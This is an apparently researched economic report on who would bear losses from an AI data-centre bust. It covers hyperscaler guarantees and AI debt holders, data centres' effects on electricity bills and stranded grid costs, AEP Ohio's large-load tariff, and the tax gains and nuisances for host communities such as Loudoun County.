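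The Fed estimates that more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing was outstanding in October 2026. If all of it financed projects like these, lenders would lose about $98 billion without guarantees, or about $24 billion if guarantors paid about $73 billion. The actual loss on this debt would probably be smaller, because technology companies with strong credit issued most of it and would keep repaying even if a project failed. Private loans outside the Fed's figure would add to the loss.

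Even $98 billion is only a little over 1% of the $7.8 trillion that American households would lose on their shares in the same scenario. The 40% fall in the guarantors' share prices already accounts for their $73 billion, so that sum is not an extra loss.

The lenders' row of the table should also include the extra interest they earn. Hyperion's bonds paid about 2.25 percentage points more than US government bonds, according to a note on invest24. If lenders to all five projects earned that much extra, they would collect about $1 billion a year on their $45 billion, enough to cover the $4 billion loss after four years. As a group, they would then be no worse off than if they had bought government bonds, although those who lent to the abandoned project would be. Anyone who bought the debt shortly before the tenant left would have collected almost no interest to offset the loss.

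### What the Fed and the ECB counted

The Fed's figure of $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments covers seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. More than $1 trillion of that is leases that have not begun. The rest, more than $2 trillion, is residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays for an agreed amount whether or not it uses it.

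Cape Fear Advisors, a small advisory firm, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion at the end of June. This consisted of $1.14 trillion of leases, $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, and $115 billion of guarantees. Guarantees were about 4% of the total, and Nvidia's later Ohio guarantee would raise that share to about 7%. Some of the commitments have little to do with AI. For example, Alphabet's $707 billion of supply contracts includes content as well as energy. The total also includes both the future rent and the guarantee on Hyperion, which depend on the same buildings.

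The ECB's $4 trillion figure covers the same seven companies plus Anthropic. Anthropic gets computing power from Amazon and Alphabet, so its commitments probably explain part of the gap, and the difference in method may explain the rest. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Bank of England's figure of just over $4 trillion for the hyperscalers also includes ordinary debt, so it isn't directly comparable with the ECB's.

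The Fed does not discount future lease payments, which makes a large difference to its total. A 15-year lease at $1 billion a year adds $15 billion, but a loan with the same payments at 5% interest would be about $10.4 billion.

These guarantees and leases are promises by rich companies. If the companies keep them, their shareholders pay for any capacity the companies do not need, and the developers' lenders are repaid. The promises therefore move losses from lenders, which include insurers and pension funds investing many ordinary people's savings, to the owners of technology shares, who are mostly rich. Lenders lose this protection only if the companies cannot pay or have a contractual way out, such as Meta's option to leave after four years.

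The Fed's figures of $680 billion issued by October and $1.1 trillion outstanding cover public deals and bonds sold to large institutions under Rule 144A, but omit some private placements, according to EconoTimes. Barr said in November that the seven companies' own recorded debt would probably pass $800 billion before the end of the year, but EconoTimes reported that it had already done so by mid-year, so it is unclear when it passed that mark.

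The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private-credit funds and utilities. This total overlaps with the other figures, since a bank may lend to a fund that lends the same money to a developer.

### Who holds the debt

The Fed finds that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private-debt vehicles hold the riskier parts of the debt. High-yield bond funds buy the bonds of financially weaker companies. Business development companies lend mainly to smaller businesses, and many sell shares to the public. Pension funds own some AI debt directly and more through private-credit funds.

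Each kind of holder passes a loss on to households differently.

| Holder | Who bears a loss first | Who bears it if the loss is very large |
|---|---|---|
| Bond funds | Savers in the fund, at once | The same savers |
| Life insurers | The insurer's owners | Policyholders, if the insurer fails |
| Traditional pension funds | Employers, and so shareholders or taxpayers | Members, if the employer fails or cuts benefits |
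| Banks | The bank's shareholders | Its bondholders, then the deposit insurer |
| Private-credit funds | The fund's investors | Banks that lent to the fund |

The last row matters because many funds borrow as well as lend. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund told the ECB's 2026 forum that his biggest worry was borrowing by both the companies and their investors, according to the news site ChannelNews. Suppose a fund raises $6 billion from investors, borrows $4 billion from a bank and lends all $10 billion. If its lending includes the $2 billion junior loan in the example and that loan becomes worthless, the fund's loans lose 20% of their value, but its investors lose 33% of their money. The bank loses nothing unless the fund loses more than $6 billion.

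Investors may be unable to leave a fund while this happens. According to 樊's summary of the Fed's report, the prices of business development companies have fallen, funds are still limiting withdrawals, and investors are taking out more than they put in. The limits protect the remaining investors from forced sales of loans, but they also hold back cash that other investors need.

Most households lose little on data-centre debt. If the nurse's $50,000 retirement fund held $1,000 of project debt (an invented figure), she would lose about $89 in the common scenario without guarantees and $22 with them, compared with her $6,000 loss on shares. A retired couple with a large part of their savings in a single private-credit fund could lose much more, and no average would reflect the size of their loss.

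### Where the data run out

The types of data-centre debt holder are known, but there are no reliable figures for how much each type holds. The Fed says private deals make the total hard to measure, and without a total nobody can work out the shares. International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026) reported on 3 December that existing data may also miss banks' indirect exposure through private-credit funds.

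The Fed has begun to fill the gap. In October it published Stefanescu's *Introducing Private Credit into the Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026), which concerns the national record of who owns and owes what. Stefanescu's *U.S. Private Credit Vehicles* (2026) followed in November. It covers the funds' aggregate balance sheets, which cannot show which fund lent to which data centre.

Losses are even harder to trace from the fund to the household. A pension fund may report an investment in a private-credit fund without listing that fund's loans, and a life insurer's customers have no reason to ask about such loans. Barr warned that this opacity can make sell-offs worse, because investors who cannot tell which funds hold the bad loans may sell their stakes in all the funds. A fund with no data-centre loans could then lose value too.

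### The comparison with 2008

Maria Leonor Puga and five other ECB economists compare AI debt with the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis in *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (2026). Besides circular financing and loans that outlast the equipment, they point to debt-like commitments kept off balance sheets, credit ratings that bond investors may not trust, and heavy borrowing outside the banking system.

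The strongest resemblance is that hidden debts can return to a company's balance sheet. Lichtenberg recalls that in December 2007 Citigroup said it would take back $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet vehicles to prevent downgrades and fire sales. The ECB describes a slower version for AI, in which disappointing earnings gradually bring the full debt of the build-out onto companies' balance sheets and worsen their credit ratings. A hyperscaler might even do more than its guarantee requires to keep lenders willing to fund its next project.

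Data-centre debts also resemble mortgages before 2008 in that loans which look separate can fail together. Senior investors in bundles of mortgages thought they were safe because they did not expect house prices to fall across the whole country at once. Suppose five data centres each have a one-in-five chance of losing their tenant. The chance that all five do is about 1 in 3,000 if the tenants are unrelated, but 1 in 5 if one company rents them all. AI debt depends on a handful of tenants, and some of them depend on the same investors, so buying debt from many projects spreads the risk less than it seems to.

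The biggest difference is the strength of the companies behind the promises. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26% from the year before. Its operating income fell 37% because costs rose 68%, but at $13 billion it was still enough to pay the interest on Hyperion's debt for about seven years. Part of the rise in costs may come from a reserve of undisclosed size for a $25 billion penalty in New Mexico, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*. Rijo also puts Meta's AI commitments at $454.5 billion, almost nine years of operating income at that quarter's rate. Meta can easily afford one Hyperion, but it would be harder for it to afford abandoning everything it has promised to pay for, though the payments are due over many years.

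Banks are also in better shape. Their regulatory capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, is near a record high, according to 樊's summary. If the largest banks lost 5.7% of their $1 trillion exposure, the rate for senior lenders in the five unguaranteed projects, they would lose about $57 billion. Their actual loss rate should be lower, since much of the exposure is to technology giants and utilities. But life insurers, which hold some of the riskier AI debt, still have historically high borrowing relative to their capital, according to the same summary.

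American private credit is about as large in dollars as the $1.5 trillion subprime mortgage market was in 2006, according to the ECB, as reported by the Catalan newspaper Ara. Because the economy has grown since then, the ECB estimates that a collapse would have roughly half the direct impact. Private credit includes loans to every industry, so the part that finances AI is smaller. The ECB adds that private credit funds borrow little and that most of their money is long-term, so a run like those of 2008 is less likely. Slok made a similar case about pension funds and insurers.

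In its May 2026 review the ECB simulated a severe shock to private credit worldwide and found only "limited" direct losses for euro-area institutions, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Indirect losses were larger, particularly for insurers and pension funds, as the prices of shares, high-yield bonds and loans to indebted companies fell. Direct losses on AI debt should also stay limited only as long as euro-area investors' holdings are modest, but big technology companies are now selling them bonds in euros. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) identifies those bonds as euro-area investors' direct exposure. The ECB's November review also warned that banks with little AI exposure could suffer through their links to funds and insurers.

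On this evidence, a reversal is more likely to bring slow losses for investors than a run on the banks. *Financing the AI boom* similarly described the risks to financial stability as moderate in January, provided AI companies met high earnings expectations. Market professionals have since grown more worried. In a New York Fed survey in September and October, 87% of 23 contacts named AI as a leading potential shock to the financial system, up from 50% of 20 contacts in the spring.

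Losses on Hyperion itself would take years to appear. Construction is due to continue through 2030. If the leases start then, Meta will first have to decide in 2034 whether to stay. Until then, the project's lenders could keep collecting interest whatever happened to AI share prices.

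## Measuring what electricity customers pay

Meta has given Hyperion's lenders a guarantee in case it leaves the campus, but somebody also has to pay for the power plants. *Boom or bust* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2025) reports that Entergy, the local utility, planned to spend $3.2 billion on three gas plants to serve the campus, and that gas plants typically run for 30 years while data centres sign power contracts for 10 or 15. If Meta left and nobody took its place, Entergy's other customers could end up paying the remaining cost of the plants. Data centres also affect bills long before anyone leaves, and researchers disagree about whether they have raised or lowered bills so far.

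### Three ways bills rise

Data centres can raise the price of energy itself. A grid operator runs the cheapest power plants first, then more expensive ones as demand rises. In many wholesale markets, the most expensive plant running sets the price that all the plants receive. Suppose a region's cheap plants can supply 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) an hour at $30 per MWh, and the next plants cost $50 per MWh. Existing customers use 900 MWh and pay $30 for each. If a data centre adds 200 MWh of demand, the more expensive plants start up and everyone pays $50. Existing customers then pay $18,000 more for that hour's power. This is a transfer, because all of it goes to the owners of the cheap plants as extra profit. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) finds that the price increase is largest when spare supply is short.

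Customers also pay plant owners to be available. PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, DC. It holds auctions in which owners offer to have generating capacity ready in a later year. Electricity suppliers pay the auction price for the capacity their customers may need and pass on the cost. The July 2026 auction ended at the legal maximum of $325 a day for each megawatt, according to BTW Media. At that price, a household that needs 3 kilowatts at peak costs its supplier about $356 a year, compared with about $110 at a price of $100. Because the auction price depends on a forecast of demand, a planned data centre can raise bills before it is built.

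Finally, a data centre may need new lines and substations. The utility recovers their cost over decades, plus a return for its investors, and a regulator decides how to divide the charge among customers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated that utilities spent $4.3 billion in 2024 extending transmission lines to data centres, according to Klaus and MacCarthy. All of a utility's customers usually share such costs.

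### How a data centre can lower bills

Most of a grid's cost is fixed, so selling more electricity lowers the charge per unit. Suppose a utility's equipment costs $500 million a year and its customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), the unit on household bills. The fixed cost is then 5 cents per kWh. If a data centre uses another 2 billion kWh, needs no new equipment and pays the same rate as everyone else, the fixed cost falls to about 4.2 cents per kWh. If the utility has to spend $60 million a year on new equipment for the data centre, it falls only to about 4.7 cents. Existing customers break even if the new equipment costs $100 million a year, because that adds 5 cents of fixed cost for each new kWh.

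A higher energy price can cancel the saving. If the data centre raises the price of energy by half a cent per kWh, other customers are about 0.3 cents better off without the new equipment and about 0.2 cents worse off with it. Small changes in the assumptions therefore determine whether a data centre lowers or raises other customers' costs. The consultancy Brattle lists the main factors as spare capacity, the cost of new equipment compared with old, customers' exposure to market prices, and the accuracy of demand forecasts.

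The saving also depends on the data centre staying. If it leaves after the utility has built the new equipment, fixed costs of $560 million a year are again spread over 10 billion kWh. That is 5.6 cents per kWh, more than before the data centre came.

### What researchers have found

People who doubt that data centres raise bills usually cite a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Brattle, published in a journal as Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025), *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*. It compares price changes in 48 states between 2019 and 2024, allowing for other influences such as gas prices and California's wildfires. In states where demand grew 10% more, prices ended up about 0.6 cents per kWh lower, after inflation. For households alone, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. The study covers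 growth in all electricity demand, including from factories and shops as well as data centres.

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates how data centres affect household electricity prices. A simple comparison between states could mislead because developers may choose states where power is cheap. The paper instead uses the 1947 plan for the interstate highways to predict where data centres were built. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow the highways and data centres tend to follow the cables, so the prediction doesn't depend on today's electricity prices. By this method, a 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered household prices by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024.

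That result depends heavily on the highway plan. Ordinary comparisons in the same study gave effects close to zero, and the link between highways and data centres over the full period was weaker than statisticians usually want. Because the plan never changes, the study also had to compare different states instead of following each one over time. It gives stronger evidence that data centres did not raise average prices before 2025 than that they lowered them much.

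Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci (2026), in *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices*, find that ten more data centres raised electricity prices by 13%, and a single hyperscale one raised them by 4%. Prices rose more for households than for businesses. They matched data centres to the territories of the utilities that supply them and studied the years after AI investment took off. They also tested whether prices rose faster, when national investment surged, in areas that had more fibre before the AI boom. This method works only if nothing else pushed up prices in those areas at the same time.

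The findings of *Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) fall between those of the other studies. The paper followed American utilities from 2010 to 2024 and found that the arrival of data centres raised household prices by 2.1% and average prices by 2.7%. For investor-owned utilities, the average increase was 5.6%. Prices rose less where utilities' equipment became more heavily used, which is consistent with the fixed-cost argument.

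Other researchers have modelled power systems to estimate what prices would be without data centres. Seán Fearon, a fellow at the research centre CUSP, did this for Ireland in its report *The Cost of Data Centres* (2026), which the campaign groups Beyond Fossil Fuels and Friends of the Earth Ireland commissioned. He estimates from hourly data that data centres made gas plants set the wholesale price more often, which cost the average Irish household €360 between 2015 and 2023. The total for all households may have been as high as €715 million, according to the Irish Examiner's *Report warns of higher energy costs in the next decade*. His scenarios for future growth add between €295 and €644 per household.

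*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models Texas in 2030, adding 371 announced data centres with a total demand of 38.9 gigawatts and working out the cheapest way to supply them. With 2023 weather, households pay 1.64 cents more per kWh between May and October. Wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and new transmission lines for the rest. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on the year's weather, and falls to 0.92 cents if companies can build gas plants beside the data centres.

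Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimated that existing and forecast data centres had added $10.48 per MWh to the wholesale price so far in 2026 through capacity payments alone, which was 9% of the price (Utility Dive, 2026). If the nurse in Virginia uses 1,000 kWh a month and her utility passes on the whole amount, she pays an extra $10.48 a month, close to the $10 assumed earlier.

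| Source | Place and period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser and colleagues | 48 US states, 2019–24 | States with faster and slower growth in demand | 10% more demand: 0.6 cents per kWh lower |
| Watten and colleagues | 48 US states, 2015–24 | States with more and fewer data centres, predicted from the highway plan | 10% more data-centre capacity: household prices 0.4% lower |
| Meeks and colleagues | US utilities, 2010–24 | Prices as data centres arrive | Household prices 2.1% higher |
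| Scalera and colleagues | US utility territories, since the AI surge | Areas with more and less older fibre | Ten more data centres: 13% higher |
| CUSP | Ireland, 2015–23 | Modelled wholesale prices with and without data centres | About €40 a year per household |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas, summer 2030 | Modelled grid with and without planned data centres | Household prices 1.64 cents per kWh higher |
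| Monitoring Analytics, in Utility Dive | PJM, 2026 | Capacity payments due to data centres | Wholesale price 1.05 cents per kWh higher |

### Why the results disagree

The studies that find lower prices use data that end in 2024, just before the market tightened. PJM's capacity prices for 2025/26 rose by a record amount, and wholesale power there cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54% from 2024. Klaus and MacCarthy argue that utilities had spare capacity between 2019 and 2024, so new customers could share the cost of existing equipment. They doubt that utilities have enough spare capacity left for the planned data centres. Ryan Hledik, a Brattle co-author of the Berkeley study, has agreed that utilities are running into limits and that other customers' rates could rise. Watten and colleagues give a similar warning about their own result.

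The study period cannot fully explain the difference in results, because Meeks and colleagues also stop in 2024 and find an increase. They look at individual utilities, and a state's average can hide a large rise in one utility's territory. They also find larger effects in states that opened their electricity markets to competition, where wholesale prices tend to affect bills more directly. Watten and colleagues exclude households that buy power and delivery from separate companies, an arrangement common in some of those states. Their data still cover 93% of household sales, so the exclusion probably explains only a small part of the difference.

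Ireland is an unusual place to measure the effect. Its grid is small and depends on gas, and data centres used 21% of its electricity in 2023, compared with about 4.5% in the United States in 2024. A large rise in Irish prices is believable, but it would not imply a similar rise in a place like Nebraska.

The PJM and Irish figures also measure only one effect of data centres on bills. They leave out the money data centres contribute towards the grid's fixed costs, so they will almost always show an increase. The studies of retail prices include all the effects. If a household in PJM paid $10 a month more for capacity and $4 less for lines, the monitor's figure would show a $10 increase and a study of its bills would show a $6 increase, and both would be right.

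The time horizon may matter most. Watten and colleagues found no effect when they looked only at year-to-year changes, which suggests that savings take years to appear. Prices can rise at once, because a new data centre competes for power from existing plants. *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks* (Crampes and Estache, 2026) derives the same sequence from a simple theoretical model, in which existing customers lose in the short run and recover later only if the data centre pays for the capacity it needs and doesn't have too much bargaining power.

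Virginia fits this pattern so far. Data centres use more than a fifth of the state's electricity, yet household electricity prices there rose at about the average American rate between 2015 and 2024. A review for the state legislature found that rates "appropriately allocate costs" to data centres, according to AEI's *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills*. But Klaus and MacCarthy report that a spokesman for Dominion, the state's largest utility, projected that the average household bill will rise 50% by 2039 because of new data centres.

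The "boom" column of the table should therefore show a loss for customers in PJM since 2025 and an effect close to zero for many other Americans before then. There is no sound way to combine these studies into one national figure.

### What falls when the boom ends

A reversal would lower some of these charges quickly and leave others in place for decades. Energy prices would respond first, because fewer new data centres would reduce the need for expensive power plants. Zhou and colleagues estimate that if only half of the announced data-centre demand in Texas appeared, the wholesale part of the household price increase would be 0.71 cents per kWh instead of 1.12. The last quarter of that demand accounts for almost a third of the increase, so customers would gain most from the first cancellations.

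Capacity prices would follow more slowly. PJM sets them years ahead, and the July 2026 auction covered the year that starts in June 2028. If companies cancelled some data centres in the meantime, customers could still pay plant owners for reserves that nobody needed. Monitoring Analytics attributed $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion in costs from the December 2025 auction to data centres, including $6.2 billion for data centres that had not been built yet, according to Utility Dive.

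The monitor's total for the last four auctions is $29.4 billion, or 46% of all the charges. PJM cautions that auction totals differ from what customers end up paying, because some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts. So the monitor's figure is an upper limit on customers' losses from those auctions.

A bust could make later auctions much cheaper. The July auction left PJM 6,831 megawatts (MW) short of the capacity it wanted. According to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's regulator, PJM expects peak summer demand to rise from 156 gigawatts (GW) in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030, largely because of data centres. A bust that removed a quarter of that growth, or 6,750 MW, would almost close the gap. Power-plant owners would then lose the extra income that customers had been paying them.

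The cost of lines does not fall when a customer leaves, and it can stay on other customers' bills for decades.

### A $1 billion line and a customer that leaves

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines for one data centre and recovers the cost over 40 years, at $25 million a year. The data centre pays the full charge for five years, a total of $125 million, and then closes. Ignoring the return on capital, the utility's other customers are left to pay the remaining $875 million. This is a stranded cost, the part of an investment that a utility has not recovered when the customer it was made for no longer needs it.

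A long contract reduces the cost left to other customers. Suppose the data centre had signed for 12 years and had to pay at least 85% of the charge whether or not it used the lines. If it closes after five years, it owes $21.25 million a year for seven more years, or about $149 million, and other customers are left with about $726 million. A 60% minimum would leave them with $770 million over the same 12 years but only $650 million over 20 years, so the length of the contract matters more here than the percentage.

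Utilities also earn a return on whatever they have not yet recovered, because they raised the money from lenders and shareholders. If the return is 8% a year, the charge in the sixth year is $95 million, made up of $25 million of the original cost and $70 million of return on the remaining $875 million. The charge then falls by $2 million a year. Without a contract, other customers pay about $2.1 billion over the remaining 35 years. Discounted at the same 8%, those payments are worth $875 million on the day the data centre closes.

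The simple calculation understates the contract's value because the contract's payments cover the years when the charge is highest. The departed customer's payments are worth about $397 million on the day it closes, which leaves other customers to pay $478 million instead of $726 million.

A new customer can help even more if, for example, it arrives three years after the closure, takes over the whole line and stays until the end.

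| After the data centre closes | Cost to other customers, ignoring the return | Value of that cost with an 8% return |
|---|---|---|
| No contract, no new customer | $875 million | $875 million |
| 12-year contract, no new customer | $726 million | $478 million |
| No contract, new customer after three years | $75 million | $240 million |
| 12-year contract, new customer after three years | $11 million | $36 million |

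If the new customer needed only half the line, the cost without a contract would be $475 million excluding the return, or $557 million including it. New customers will be hardest to find during a bust, when other data centres are also closing, and for lines built to remote campuses.

The contract delays much of the cost to households. If a million households paid the whole charge, each would pay $95 in the sixth year without a contract and about $14 with one. But when the contract ended after the twelfth year, each household's yearly cost would rise from about $12 to $81.

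The utility's shareholders could also bear part of the loss. Regulators generally let a utility recover costs it incurred prudently, but they could refuse some of the recovery if they judged the line imprudent. Woods (2026), in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Who Gets the Bill?*, argues that such obligations can be made clear now, before any shortfall in AI demand.

In the common scenario, a utility that had spent $5 billion on five such lines would lose one of the five data centres. Without contracts, other customers would be left to pay $875 million, or 17.5% of the total. With 12-year contracts, they would be left to pay 14.5%, ignoring the return and assuming that nobody replaced the tenant.

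### Deposits, exit fees and bankrupt tenants

Many utilities now write these protections into a large-load tariff, a set of terms for very large users. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, counts at least 38 such tariffs introduced since 2018, 30 of them in 2025 and 2026.

How well other customers are protected depends on the contract's terms. Some contracts let a customer leave early by paying an exit fee. If the fee in the example equaled three years of minimum payments, about $64 million, other customers would have to cover $811 million instead of $726 million. The lower fee makes the contract easier to sign but moves some of the risk back to other customers.

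A contract is also worth little if the customer can't pay. A neocloud may already have pledged its chips to lenders, whose claim on them would come before the utility's in a bankruptcy. Or the contract may be with a special-purpose vehicle that has no assets beyond the data centre. Suppose the customer in the example goes bankrupt after five years, still owing $149 million in minimum payments. The utility holds a deposit of two years' payments, $42.5 million, and recovers 10% of the rest. It collects about $53 million, and other customers pay the remaining $822 million. Without the deposit, they would pay $860 million.

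A promise from the tenant's parent company would be safer if the parent were a hyperscaler. A deposit is most useful for weaker companies, but they also find it hardest to provide the cash. Utilities can avoid unrecovered costs altogether by making the customer pay for its equipment at the start.

### AEP Ohio

AEP Ohio, an American Electric Power subsidiary that delivers electricity in Columbus and other parts of the state, stopped accepting new data-centre requests in March 2023. More than 50 projects with a combined demand of over 30 GW were waiting, according to Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI*. That is almost a fifth of peak demand across the PJM regional grid.

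In July 2025 Ohio's utilities commission ordered new terms for data centres, adopting a settlement that AEP Ohio had reached with the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others, according to PUCO (2025). New data centres of 25 MW or more must pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, compared with 60% under the general tariff. The terms last 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up period, and customers must show that they can afford the payments, according to AEP. Customers who cancel a project owe an exit fee. Developers must also pay for a study of their demand before AEP Ohio will consider connecting them.

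Requests fell sharply once they cost money. By the deadline in September 2025, developers had paid for studies of 36 sites totaling 13,022.7 MW of demand, according to AEP Ohio (2025). Knowledge Problem and others describe the drop from 30 GW to 13 GW as a cut in the utility's forecast, but it also reflects how many developers were unwilling to pay even a fee to stay in the queue. After AEP Ohio showed the remaining developers the full contract, they signed for only 5,642 MW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks*.

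The tariff does not cover most of the data-centre demand that AEP Ohio has agreed to serve. The company signed contracts for 12,219 MW before the tariff took effect, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). That is more than two-thirds of the total of about 17,900 MW. Those customers are exempt, though AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* web page warns that a pending rate case could change this. Their contracts may contain other protections. AEP Ohio's parent company told PJM in September 2025 that take-or-pay contracts backed 77% of its projects to 2030 and letters of agreement backed the rest (AEP 2025). In a bust, AEP Ohio's other customers would be more exposed to the older contracts than to those signed under the new tariff.

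AEP Ohio's tariff also keeps some speculative projects out of PJM's demand forecasts by making developers commit money. PJM bases its capacity auctions on those forecasts, which include utilities' estimates of new demand, so speculative projects in Ohio can raise capacity prices across the region.

### Do strict terms keep out useful data centres?

Knowledge Problem argues that the tariff has discouraged investment and that its terms protect existing customers too much. It also argues that AEP Ohio overstated demand, then locked in strict terms based on that forecast. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta also opposed the settlement. According to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), their proposed alternative would have shifted more costs onto household bills. The Counsel represents households and signed the settlement, so it is not neutral.

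The fall in requests is weak evidence for the objection. Developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project while they negotiate tax breaks. Klaus and MacCarthy report an estimate by Astrid Atkinson, a former Google engineering director, that there are five to ten times as many requests as data centres built. The fall from 30 GW to 5.6 GW is a little over fivefold, so duplicate and speculative requests could account for all of it. But nobody has published what the developers behind the missing requests did next, and some may have built elsewhere because of the terms.

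The objection is stronger in theory. Suppose each data centre needs the $1 billion line from the example and also contributes $10 million a year towards the shared grid for as long as it stays. If we ignore the return on capital, a data centre that stays for 40 years is worth $400 million to other customers. One that leaves after five years costs them $825 million without a contract, or $676 million with one. If one in five leaves, the average data centre is worth $155 million to them without a contract and $185 million with one. The contract benefits other customers only if it deters fewer than about 16% of data centres, assuming it is equally likely to deter those that would stay and those that would leave.

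Strict contract terms probably deter unreliable customers more than reliable ones, because a company that expects to stay for decades loses little by promising to stay for 12 years. This makes the contract look better. The $10 million a year that a data centre pays towards the shared grid matters as much. If data centres paid nothing towards it, the average one would cost other customers $175 million without a contract, so deterring data centres would benefit those customers.

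Regulators can ease the terms without giving up much protection. AEP Ohio's tariff is more flexible for small and mid-sized data centres, and a customer can ask the company to try to transfer up to 25% of its contracted capacity to another user, according to the law firm Vorys. A transfer costs other customers nothing if the new user pays the same charge.

Even if the tariff does send some data centres to other states, Ohio's households would still feel some of their effects. If a data centre moves from Columbus to Pennsylvania, the cost of its lines moves too, but PJM supplies both places, so the data centre would still push up the price of the reserve capacity that Ohio's customers pay for.

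## Measuring the effect on local communities and public budgets

When a data centre moves from Ohio to Pennsylvania, its jobs, property tax and noise move too. These effects can last only as long as construction or for decades, and can fall on a few streets or a whole county. They can be compared by spreading each one over the years it lasts and dividing by the number of residents.

### What a host community gains and bears

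Much of the evidence comes from *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which reviews public programmes for Virginia's legislature. JLARC found that a data-centre building takes 12 to 18 months to finish and has about 1,500 workers on site at the busiest point. Once finished, a typical 250,000-square-foot building needs only about 50 full-time workers, who earn about $100,000 a year on average. The industry supported about 74,000 jobs in Virginia, counting suppliers and the shops where workers spend their pay, but 59,000 of those came from construction and last only as long as companies keep building.

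Virginia counties tax a data centre's equipment separately from its land and buildings, and the rates vary widely. JLARC calculated that a data centre with $150 million of computer equipment would pay $10.8 million over five years in one county and $0.4 million in another.

The harm to communities depends mostly on where data centres are located. A third of Virginia's data centres are near homes. Their constant low-frequency noise rarely breaks local rules and isn't loud enough to damage hearing, but some neighbours say it affects their well-being. Most data centres use no more water than a large office building, though a few use much more. Backup diesel generators produce less than 4% of Northern Virginia's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog.

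A hypothetical county of 50,000 people shows how to put these effects on one scale. It has one data centre, a $100 million building with $150 million of equipment. The 50 permanent workers live in the county and each earn $20,000 a year more than they would elsewhere. Construction gave residents $5 million of extra pay, which the table spreads over 20 years. Noise costs 300 nearby homes $2,000 a year each, and pollution does $200,000 of damage a year. The building tax is based on Loudoun County's rate, and the equipment tax on JLARC's highest and lowest results.

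| Yearly effect per resident | Highest equipment tax | Lowest equipment tax |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay, permanent jobs | +$20 | +$20 |
| Extra pay, construction | +$5 | +$5 |
| Tax on land and building | +$16 | +$16 |
| Tax on equipment | +$43 | +$2 |
| Noise | −$12 | −$12 |
| Air pollution | −$4 | −$4 |
| **Total** | **+$68** | **+$27** |

The average resident gains either way, but people living next to the data centre do not. Even at the highest tax rate, a family of three beside it gets $177 a year in tax revenue and bears noise harm valued at $2,000. In a national total, the tax cancels out because it is a transfer from the data centre's shareholders, but the noise and pollution still count as losses.

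### Loudoun County's revenue

Loudoun County, Virginia, a suburb of Washington, D.C., claims the highest concentration of data centres in the world. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that the county expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from them this year. That is about $2,900 for each of its roughly 450,000 residents. The county taxes data-centre equipment at $4.15 a year per $100 of value and real estate at 80.5 cents, according to the local newspaper Blue Ridge Leader.

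Estimates of Loudoun County's dependence on data centres vary with the year and with what counts as revenue. JLARC estimated that data centres provided 31% of local revenue in the 2023 budget year. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) gives a figure of almost 40% of tax revenue. Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), a local group's summary, attributes 45% of local taxes and 69% of the increase in those taxes to data centres.

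Loudoun County has used the money from data centres to build 32 schools and cut its real estate tax rate by 48 cents per $100 over 13 years, according to *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia* in SWVA Today. A county official estimated that data centres save the average homeowner about $3,800 a year, according to *How Loudoun County's commercial tax base initiative turned Virginia into a data center hub* in the Washington Examiner. The average homeowner's tax bill under the budget proposed for 2026 was $6,280, according to *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* in the Blue Ridge Leader, so it would be about 60% higher without data centres if the county still spent as much. But the county would probably have built less, so part of the $3,800 is the value of better schools and roads.

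Few people have put a price on the nuisance from data centres. Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired science teacher, told Marketplace she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop them. One person's answer proves little, but asking many residents the same question in a survey would give a usable figure for the table.

### When owners keep old equipment

A county that relies on taxing data-centre equipment can lose revenue even if no data centre closes. Suppose it raises $1 billion a year, including $300 million from tax on the equipment and $100 million from tax on the centres' land and buildings. If the equipment's taxable value halves, the county loses $150 million a year, or 15% of its revenue.

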